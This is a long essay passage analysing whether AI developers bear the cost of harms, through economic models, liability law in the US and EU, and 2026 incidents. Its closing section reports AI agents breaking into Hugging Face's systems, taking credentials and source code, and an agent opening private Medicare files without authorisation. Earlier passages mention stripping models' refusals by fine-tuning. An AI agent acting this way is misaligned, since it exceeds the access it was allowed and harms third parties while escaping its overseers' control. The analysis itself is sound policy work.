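Lower prices are the least obvious of the channels in premise 2. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows mathematically how they could make a developer care about accidents that cost it nothing directly. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If that happens, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider doesn't.

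The provider moves first, choosing how much data to collect for safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, and afterwards decides whether to do further safety training of its own. Finally, the agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

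a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The agency bears the cost *a* even with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents that training can reduce. Its size depends on *b*, and β determines how quickly it falls with more data. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own, but the provider's data help all the agencies at once.

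In the negotiation, each agency and the provider split the gain from their deal, taking everyone else's deals as given. Economists call this Nash-in-Nash bargaining. The provider's share of the gain, φ, measures its bargaining power. Suppose the model is worth $10 million to an agency after running costs, and φ is one half. With a subscription fee, the provider earns $5 million. If safer training saves the agency another $2 million in accidents, the model is worth $12 million and the provider earns $6 million. The provider therefore gains $1 million by preventing accidents, even though it would never have paid for them.

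This is good evidence for premise 2, at least in theory, but it also shows why premise 3 can fail. The agency saves $2 million and the provider receives half of it. The provider's bargaining power limits its incentive to improve safety, much as a low cost share does in the one-variable example. The agencies would together be better off paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen its level of safety.

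Under Tsoy's formulas for subscription fees, as long as the agencies also train the model themselves, the provider collects only a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it collects a quarter of that data. The provider invests the same amount or less when it charges by the token, because a per-token fee raises the agencies' costs with every sale and leaves less profit to share.

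When a provider underinvests, the agencies do more training of their own, and in a wide range of cases they make up the whole difference, so the public's products are no less safe. The industry still loses money, because each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Products can end up less safe when the best plan would have been for the provider to do all the work.

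Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect, because an agency that reduces its accident costs can take customers from the others. Each therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. If the agencies' products are similar enough, each also spends more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains from buying. This requires at least three agencies, and with three the similarity must be above about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with more competitors, each agency also earns less profit and so gains less from making its own product safer.

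Tsoy uses the same model to examine regulation. A minimum standard for the agencies' products changes nothing if they already meet it. A higher standard makes the agencies do more and never makes the provider do less, though a very strict one may lead the agencies to give up using the model. A minimum standard for the provider never makes the final products less safe, but it makes them safer only if it is high enough that the agencies stop training the model themselves. Below that level, the agencies cut back by as much as the provider's extra work adds. A moderate standard that leaves them some training to do still raises the industry's total profit, because it makes the provider do work that the agencies would have been willing to pay for. If the standard is too strict, the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents increase spending on safety but reduce profits. A subsidy to the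 provider could correct the shortfall without reducing profits, and the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which had a single customer firm, weak regulation could reduce safety. This does not happen in Tsoy's model, which includes competition and bargaining over fees. But Tsoy assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly, which is a strong assumption for AI.

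In Tsoy's analysis of liability, suppose the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, and the two sides can bargain over both the fee and the agencies' safety training. The provider raises its fee enough to cover the new cost, and nobody's profit or spending on safety changes. As with Coase's farmer and rancher, it doesn't matter which party the law charges if the two can easily contract with each other. Adding new liability, however, increases spending on safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may mainly shrink the business, which reduces the money that safety work can save.

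These results concern frequent, fairly small accidents that more training data make less likely. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that all the agencies are alike and that the model doesn't let any of them drive the rest out of business. The main model has no open-weight alternative. Its measure of market welfare adds profits to what consumers gain from buying, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to them. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the best level of safety spending usually rises. It can also fall, because safer training lowers costs and so increases sales, and more sales lead to more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

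The most important limit on the argument about exclusive control is that buyers in Tsoy's model pay more for a safer product because they suffer from accidents. In the ransom case, the buyer is the one who wants to do the harm, so he would pay less for a model that refused to write his intrusion tool. The clinic would pay more for such a model, but it isn't a party to the sale. Through the price, the developer bears part of the customer's loss but none of the clinic's, and in cases of misuse it can even earn more by being careless.

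### Reputation and rivals

A developer may also lose business because of a bad reputation, which could result even from harms that no customer suffers. A hosted model is publicly tied to the company that runs it, so if the press reports that criminals used it to attack clinics, hospitals may hesitate to sign a contract and politicians may call for stricter laws. Customers and victims also overlap. A bank that buys access to a model has good reason to dislike a developer that lets criminals use the same model against banks.

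This works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to a particular model, and if the people who find out care enough to leave and have somewhere better to go. These conditions are likely to hold when a coding model deletes a customer's database. But when a criminal uses several models to attack a stranger, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The developer may be the only one who could find out, and if it expects bad publicity, it has a reason not to look. A bank that stops using the model in protest loses a useful tool and is just as exposed to criminals who keep using it.

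Leaving can also be expensive for customers. Commey lists users' dependence among the private benefits of controlled access. A firm that has built its software around one company's API may tolerate many problems before rewriting it. Exclusive control is supposed to make the developer answerable to its customers, but it can also make it harder for them to leave. And when an incident damages trust in AI companies generally, the developer responsible bears only part of the lost business, while its careful rivals bear the rest.

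If reputation makes a developer bear the cost of some harms and not others, it will also affect which kinds of safety the developer spends money on. Suppose the one-variable example had two separate harms, each following the same formula. One falls on customers, with a cost share of 0.64, and the other on strangers, with a share of 0.04. The developer spends $7 million on the first and $1 million on the second. The socially optimal total is $18 million, and most of the $10 million shortfall would have protected strangers. Even so, someone who saw only the $8 million total in the company's accounts might reasonably call it responsible.

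Tsoy's analysis suggests that competition from other developers need not weaken a provider's incentive to make its model safer, even though it reduces the revenue that pays for safety. In the earlier example, the agency gains $10 million from the provider's model, or $12 million if it is safer. If a rival offers a model worth $4 million to the agency, the provider can bargain only over the difference. With φ at one half, it earns $3 million for the ordinary model and $4 million for the safer one. Both amounts are lower than before, but the reward for the extra safety is still $1 million. Tsoy finds the same effect when the alternative is an open-weight model.

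The provider must still earn enough to stay in business. Tsoy notes that if customers could switch at no cost, providers would undercut each other until none could recover its investment. The calculation again assumes that customers want the safeguard. Many would rather not have identity checks and misuse filters, so a developer that tightens them alone may lose business to more permissive rivals. The strangers it meant to protect may gain little if the people it turns away can get the same help elsewhere.

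Customers can therefore make a closed developer pay for some of the harm they suffer themselves, without going to court. They have much less reason, and less ability, to make it pay for harm to anyone else. For harm to others, premises 2 and 3 depend mainly on what victims and governments can legally recover.

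## How the law assigns the cost of misuse

We can use the ransom attack on the dental clinic to test what victims could recover. Suppose the attack costs the clinic $1 million in lost income and repairs, and a dentist who can't open the locked records gives penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, who then spends a week in hospital. In the hosted version, the attacker used a software firm's coding assistant, built on a closed developer's model. In the published version, he rented a copy of an open-weight model from a hosting company, after a stranger had trained away its refusals.

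The attacker owes both victims compensation either way. But ransom attackers are hard to find, often live abroad and may have spent the money, so the victims will look for somebody else to sue. The developer is unlikely to be criminally liable. In the UK, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an accessory to a crime must have intended to assist or encourage it, and a developer doesn't intend to help a criminal it knows nothing about. The victims can win a civil case without proving intent.

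### Negligence

The most familiar American claim is negligence. The patient would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her injury. State courts make most of this law, so it varies by state.

People generally owe a duty of care to anyone their own conduct puts at physical risk. They have no general duty to stop someone else from committing a crime, but there are exceptions, such as when they hand a dangerous thing to somebody likely to misuse it. A closed developer could come close to this exception if its monitoring flagged the attacker's account and it kept serving him. It would then resemble a shopkeeper who sells ammunition to a man who has just threatened his neighbour. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points to a related rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, under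 which a person can be liable for giving substantial assistance to another's wrongdoing. If the monitoring had not flagged the account, the developer's duty would be less certain. An open-weight developer never dealt with the attacker, so the patient would have to argue that publishing the weights was the conduct that put her at risk.

Breach is where Judge Hand's test comes in. He set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. In symbols, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

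B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. Take the 5,000 clinics that each face a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing $1 million. Their expected loss is $1 million in all. If a filter on the hosted service would prevent all of it for $400,000, counting the legitimate work it blocks, a developer that leaves the filter off is negligent.

An open-weight developer could publish the same filter with its weights, but most attackers would use a copy without it. If the filter stopped only one attack in twenty, it would prevent $50,000 of harm at a cost of $400,000, and leaving it out would not be negligent. The patient would have to name some other precaution, and with published weights most of these come before release. Suppose that filtering the training data would have cost $300,000 and prevented 40 per cent of the attacks, or $400,000 of harm. Skipping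 it would then be a breach. But she would need an expert to say that such filtering works against hacking, which no published experiment has yet tested. She could also argue that the developer should not have published the model. B would then include the release's full value to its legitimate users, which a court would find very hard to estimate.

A negligence rule can make a developer careful without making it pay for much harm. In the one-variable example, the best level of safety spending was $9 million, which left $10 million of expected harm. If courts require $9 million of care, a developer that provides it pays nothing towards the remaining harm. A developer that spends only $8 million is negligent, and if it then owes compensation for all the remaining harm, its total cost is $19.1 million. It will therefore spend the extra million. Under this rule, the argument doesn't need premise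 3, that nearly the whole harm has to come back to the developer. It does need courts to know what adequate care is, and the field has no agreed standard for testing a model before release. Courts also look mainly at how carefully a defendant carried on its business, and are less likely to consider whether it should have served so many customers.

The clinic also faces the economic loss doctrine, under which victims generally cannot recover purely financial losses through tort law, the law of civil wrongs (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*). Much of the clinic's loss is income, so it may recover little from either developer, however careless, while the patient can at least point to a physical injury.

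### The criminal in the chain of causation

The patient must next prove that the breach caused her injury. The developer will first argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, with another company's model or with none. If that is true, the developer's carelessness made no difference and it owes nothing. Developers can use this defence whether they keep exclusive control of a model or release its weights, and it gets stronger as more models acquire the same abilities.

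Even when an injury would not have happened without the defendant's breach, the breach may be too remote from the injury to create liability. Courts call the required connection proximate cause, and a later crime by someone else can break it. The crime usually doesn't break it when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken street door after a series of burglaries can be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks. By the same reasoning, a closed developer that carelessly built its misuse filter would have trouble arguing that misuse was unforeseeable.

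Yao notes that nobody can predict which false statement a model will produce or which route an autonomous agent will take, which raises the question of how precisely a developer must foresee a harm. Some scholars answer that courts need only ask whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test helps to establish a duty, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault among several people who contributed to the harm. Misuse is easier to foresee than most agent failures, because developers test for it and publish reports about it. But Nobel and colleagues warn that claimants can use safety evaluations and operating records as evidence, so fear of liability can lead a developer to keep them secret.

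In the version where the weights are published, a modifier, an uploader and a hosting company all stand between the developer and the attacker. Nobel and colleagues describe two defences this gives the developer. It can argue that it was not a proximate cause of what others did, because it had given up control. It can also argue that it should not be held at fault for failing to build safeguards that a person with the weights could not remove, because nobody could have built them.

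The first defence looks weaker given how many altered models are on Hugging Face. A developer that publishes weights today can expect somebody to train away the refusals within days, and a court that accepts foreseeability in general terms could find that the modification was foreseeable. The second defence is better, but it answers only the complaint that the safeguards were weak, not the complaint that the developer released a model whose safeguards it knew would not last.

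A product-defect claim, which in many states requires no proof of carelessness, faces the same difficulty. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Where it does, the claimant must usually show that a safer design was available, and the traditional rule also requires that the product reached its user without substantial change. The hosted model reached the attacker as its developer and the software firm intended, but the altered copy had lost the refusals that made up much of the original's safety.

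All this assumes that the patient knows which model was involved. Yao proposes treating the log of the user's exchange with the AI as the main evidence in such cases. A closed developer may have that log, unless the customer used a service that keeps no records, and a court can order the developer to produce it. If the weights were published, a hosting company may have a log, but there is none if the attacker ran the model at home. Nobel and colleagues conclude that once a model has spread, victims often cannot trace the harm to anyone who controlled its use.

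### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union has rewritten its law on defective products to cover software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law. That includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, unless someone substantially modifies it and supplies the result commercially after 9 December. Member states must write the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), while Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed a similar extension to software and AI, but Legal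 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects no final report before late 2027.

Liability under the directive is strict. The victim must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it over a network, so the two versions of the case initially look alike.

The clinic can't use the directive in either case, because only natural persons can claim, not companies. A dentist who owned the practice personally still couldn't claim for professional data or for equipment used only for work. The directive also doesn't cover purely economic loss. The patient can claim for her injury, and if the attacker had wiped a family's photographs from a home computer, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. Most of the loss from an attack on a business therefore falls outside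 the directive, although national negligence law may still cover some of it.

The patient still has to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. This may be her hardest task, because a model that writes an intrusion tool on request has done what its user wanted. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, count some misuse as foreseeable use, but their examples are careless machine operators and children, and a ransom attack is very different from both. A court must also consider whether a product intended to prevent damage has failed to do so, and her lawyer could argue that a misuse filter is such a product. If she does prove a defect that contributed to her injury, the attacker's crime will not reduce what the developer owes her. The European Parliament and Council state this rule expressly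 and mention hackers who exploit a product's weakness.

**Control after sale.** A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence when the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, which a closed developer can do until it retires the model. If attackers discover in March how to get round the developer's filter, and the developer has done nothing by June, it cannot defend itself by showing that the filter was sound in January. It is also harder for the developer to argue that science could not have revealed the defect, because discoveries made while it has control count against it.

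An open-weight developer will argue that its control ended when it published the weights. It can offer a safer version, but the recitals excuse a manufacturer when someone else decides whether to install the update. If a court accepted this argument, it would judge the published model's safety as of its release.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. The stranger who altered the model in the ransom case may have uploaded it as a hobby, in which case he isn't liable as a manufacturer, and the patient probably can't find him anyway. She has a better chance against the hosting company, which supplied the altered model for money. If no responsible manufacturer or importer in the EU can be identified, she can ask the company to name one or to name its own supplier. If it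 fails to do so within a month, she can hold it liable as a distributor. So even when the weights are published, the directive gives the patient a business to sue if the attacker got the model through one, but not if he ran the altered copy at home without one.

The definition of a substantial modification could leave the original developer liable for an altered copy of its model. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A developer that tested what would happen if someone trained away the model's refusals has foreseen that change, so the altered copy might not count as a new product with a new manufacturer. More thorough testing could therefore leave a developer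 with more liability, which would be an odd result.

The second definition is of control, which a manufacturer also has when it "authorises or consents to" another person's modification. Open-weight licences commonly give everybody permission to modify. A victim could therefore argue that every altered copy remains within the developer's control under the directive, even if the developer doesn't know the copy exists. The developer would reply that a general permission is not consent to a particular change. It could cite a recital under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to an add-on merely by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it. But granting a licence goes further than not forbidding something, so the victim's argument is serious. No court has yet had the chance to rule on it.

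**Open-source software.** The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that puts a model on Hugging Face will usually be exempt, and a company that builds the model into a product for sale is liable instead. But supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Moonshot publishes weights and sells hosted access to the same models, so it would struggle to present the download as non-commercial. The recitals also describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely modify and redistribute. A model with a restrictive licence, or one published without its code, may not fit that description.

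A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely to be right. These rules help most against a defendant that has records. Germany goes further and lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as software and service providers, according to A&O Shearman. A German court could order a hosting company to hand over its logs in a case against someone else, but no presumption follows if the company fails to do so.

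The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims that fall outside the product directive depend on each country's own law. In Italy, people harmed by AI systems have had a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers since 30 September 2026 (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). When the European Parliament debated the matter in October 2026, Socialists and Greens wanted the AI Liability Directive back, while the centre-right thought the existing rules were sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

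### The AI Act's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs, and the Commission can fine those that ignore them. The fines do not go to victims, but they can still give developers a financial reason to be careful.

Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source developers are exempt from these three duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution and involves no monetisation. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

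The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Frontier developers are the most likely to exceed the threshold, so the exemption mainly benefits developers of smaller models. It may also leave victims with one fewer party to sue, because under the product liability directive a foreign manufacturer's EU representative can be liable alongside it, and an exempt developer doesn't have to appoint one.

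Under the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, which doesn't bind the courts, a modifier takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A modifier who exceeds the threshold normally has to document only the changes. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

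Someone who strips out safeguards will use far less than a third of the computing that went into the original training. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attempt to restore filtered knowledge used about 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, that is 0.05 per cent of the original training, and the attempt would have had to be about 600 times as large to reach the threshold. The test spares thousands of harmless modifiers a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

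### American statutes

California came close to making developers responsible for modified copies of their models. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. This duty would have extended to "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as the modifier's own model only if the modifier had spent more than $10 million on computing for the fine-tuning.

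The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Nobel and colleagues think that open-weight frontier developers could not have met the bill's obligations once copies were in circulation, but the final text limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. The duty of care over derivatives was probably the greater threat to open-weight developers, because it would have required them to consider, before publishing a model, what someone with a few million dollars could do by modifying it.

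The laws California has enacted are more modest. Yao explains that under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law does little for the victim of a human attacker. SB 53 requires both closed and open-weight frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but victims get no new right to damages. However, if a developer breaks its published framework, a claimant can use the framework as evidence of what the developer thought reasonable care required.

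The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue the hacker but bars suits under the Act over negligently designed software. A claim against an AI developer therefore has to rest on other law, usually state law. Another federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Lawyers dispute whether it covers what a company's own model writes. A site that stores weights uploaded by its users has a better argument for protection, so the victim in the published version could have one fewer defendant to sue.

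### Giving up control to avoid responsibility

The closed developer's legal position was worse at nearly every step because it could have noticed the attacker, updated the filter or kept a log. The open-weight developer could do none of this after release, and the law seldom blames people for failing to do what they cannot do. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible kind of release "may carry the least legal risk". Krook describes a more general version of the problem, the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias identified in 2004. When a manufacturer can no longer control what a machine does, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible.

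If a developer's cost share χ differs between hosting a model and publishing its weights, the difference can change which one it chooses. Suppose that hosting earns $100 million and causes $40 million of expected harm, of which the developer bears half, leaving it with $80 million. Publishing earns $85 million and causes $60 million of expected harm, but the developer bears only 5 per cent of it and is left with $82 million. It therefore publishes, although its revenue is $15 million lower and the harm $20 million higher. If it bore half the harm in both cases, publishing would leave it with $55 million, and it would host the model instead. The example leaves out what other people gain from published weights, which may be worth more than the extra harm, but those gains aren't the developer's reason for publishing.

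A closed developer is also tempted, though less strongly, to avoid learning about misuse, because the more its monitoring reveals, the harder it is to deny that it should have acted. It can reduce what it knows by keeping fewer records.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, gives the best reply to the paradox in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es. He accepts that responsibility should follow control, but argues that an open-weight developer had some control and that everyone involved should answer for their own decisions. The developer decides how to train and test the model, what to document, and whether to release it. A site such as Hugging Face decides which checks to run on uploaded files. Whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users control whether they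 deliberately misuse it.

He uses Drupal as an example. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the project isn't responsible merely because its code was used. But the project controls how it handles a reported security flaw, and it is responsible for that.

On this view, the open-weight developer controlled the decision to release the weights, and a court can examine that decision like any other. A driver who jumps out of a moving car is liable for the crash even though he was no longer steering. The patient's best case against the developer would therefore rest on what its tests had shown before release, what it knew then about people who modify models, and what it could have removed from the training data. Existing negligence law can accommodate this claim, and so can the EU directive if the model was less safe when published than people could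 expect.

Buytaert's principle doesn't specify how much of the harm each participant should pay for, so the developer's share could still be small. His comparison with bars also supports the opposing side better than his own. Many American states make a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts somebody. The bartender can see the customer, and a closed developer can to some extent see its users. Someone who publishes weights is more like someone who publishes a recipe for gin. They don't see who uses it, so the case against them has to rest on the recipe itself.

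Buytaert favours open weights. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. His test is deliberately hard to meet. It covers only mass casualties and comparable disasters, so the clinic and its patient would have to rely on compensation afterwards.

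### Developers that cannot pay

A defendant can't pay more in compensation than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion causes $50 billion of damage. A court can award the full amount, but the developer can pay at most a tenth of it, so its χ for that disaster is no higher than 0.1. A company has no financial reason to worry about damages it can't pay, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

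A precaution that removes the risk altogether is then worth at most a tenth as much to the developer as to society. For precautions that only make the disaster smaller, the fraction is even lower. If an emergency shutdown would cut the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion, the developer would save nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

In the one-variable example, under strict liability, a developer that can pay only a tenth of the damages (χ = 0.1) spends about $2.2 million on safety instead of $9 million, and expected harm rises from $10 million to almost $32 million. A negligence rule gives the developer a stronger reason to take care, because taking the required care frees it from all liability. If courts require $9 million of care, the developer compares that sum with the lowest expected cost of being negligent, which is 20√χ − 1 in millions of dollars. The two are equal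 when χ is one quarter, so a developer that can pay more than a quarter of the damages will take full care, whereas under strict liability it would do so only if it could pay all of them. When χ is 0.1, being negligent costs only about $5.3 million, so the developer does not take the required care.

A developer that publishes weights may be richer than one that keeps them closed. Amazon, Google and Meta publish weights and could pay very large judgments, while a young closed developer may have little apart from rented computers and a model that becomes worthless after a disaster. Publishing weights does, however, add people to the chain who own almost nothing, such as a hobbyist who altered the model. Victims may also be unable to collect from a rich developer abroad. An American judgment against a company in Beijing is worth little unless the company has assets or customers in the United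 States. The EU directive partly addresses these problems. It makes importers and EU representatives liable for foreign manufacturers, and it lets member states set up funds for victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

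## What closed developers paid for harms in 2026

A developer whose model causes harm can suffer losses other than a court judgment. In 2026, models run by closed developers broke into other organisations' computers, and families and state governments pursued a chatbot company over children who had hurt or killed themselves. This section examines what these companies lost and what the people they harmed got back.

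The models broke in on their own, mostly while their developers were testing them, and no customer had asked for the break-ins. The incidents are evidence about χ, the developer's cost share, for accidents of this kind, but they are weak evidence about who pays when a customer misuses a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which give access to the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's investigation later found its agents had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems, private networks, code repositories and internal messaging, and had downloaded source code. The agents did much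 of this within 13 hours.

By 28 July OpenAI had found four more services that its agents had breached, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there could be others. According to a Reuters report collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a technology company in New York.

OpenAI's best documented cost is its own clean-up. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the company used 3 million hours of processor time to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, most likely about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the processors from its research budget, in which case its main loss was the research it didn't do. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings.

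None of that money went to Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences. As of late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI did publish a technical report on the incident in August. Delangue had not sued, and no regulator had ordered OpenAI to disclose anything.

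To win a lawsuit over the hack, Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. It would not have to prove this if an OpenAI employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, because OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains that this rule doesn't extend to AI agents, because the law treats them neither as employees nor as persons with duties of their own. Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI should not have weakened the models' safeguards for the test. Weil doubts that this was clearly unreasonable, since such tests are useful and OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet. He points out that the usual practical obstacles to a suit were missing, because OpenAI had identified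 itself, had described its decisions in public and could afford to pay.

In August, a month after Weil wrote, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the open internet by 26 May, about seven weeks before the break-in, and that one of its teams had noticed. The company conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This should make carelessness easier to argue, because a claimant can now point to a specific precaution, stopping the tests until the hole was closed. Hugging Face may have had other reasons not to sue, because its business depends on AI developers, including OpenAI, publishing models on its site.

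The cost share, χ, depends on what the developer loses, whoever receives the money, so it includes OpenAI's $7 million clean-up even though Hugging Face got nothing from it. Nobody has published an estimate of the victims' losses, so the size of χ here is uncertain. The clean-up alone would equal 140 per cent of the harm if those losses were $5 million, and 14 per cent if they were $50 million.

Even the first of these figures wouldn't show that developers bear the full cost of break-ins, because some break-ins probably never come to light. Suppose ten incidents each do $5 million of harm, but only one becomes public, costing its developer $7 million. That is again 14 per cent of the total harm of $50 million. The incentive would be right only if the public incident had cost the developer $50 million.

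Linking this incident to OpenAI depended largely on OpenAI itself. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but did not learn whose model it was until OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. OpenAI deserves credit for coming forward, but it had held the logs all along, and Delangue told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why any frontier developer wouldn't watch its agents' logs constantly. The holder of the weights can take this precaution more easily than anyone else. The prospect of paying for an accident had not been enough to make OpenAI take it in time, although people can overlook warnings even when they have every reason to heed them.

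### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting figures on public medical spending in Australia gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent visited three government websites, where it collected public information and opened private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor.

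OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. It told the government in September by emailing a low-level public inbox. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the police had opened no investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police saw no need for further action. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

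OpenAI has therefore paid no penalty, and there is no report of it compensating the government, which had to have its own agencies review the incident. The company did have to answer questions from a parliamentary inquiry, and it will be subject to new rules. On 10 November, Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and would require companies to report breaches. The government will also consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

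These rules could raise χ for the next breach, but they won't make OpenAI pay for this one. They will also apply to its competitors. A developer whose accident leads to a new regulation bears only part of the cost of complying with it, and doesn't fall behind its rivals as a result.

Until the law changes, developers can choose whether to tell victims about a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Such a duty would help careful developers, which may currently fare worse for disclosing a breach than a company that never looks for one.

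After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic investigated its own models and found three unrelated cases of the same kind, Forlini reports. It is unclear what these cases cost Anthropic or whether the victims recovered anything. They provide some evidence that reputational pressure extends across companies, since one developer's scandal led another to check its own record and publish the result. They also show that a developer can have full control of a model without knowing that the model has broken into somebody's computers.

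### Chatbots and self-harm

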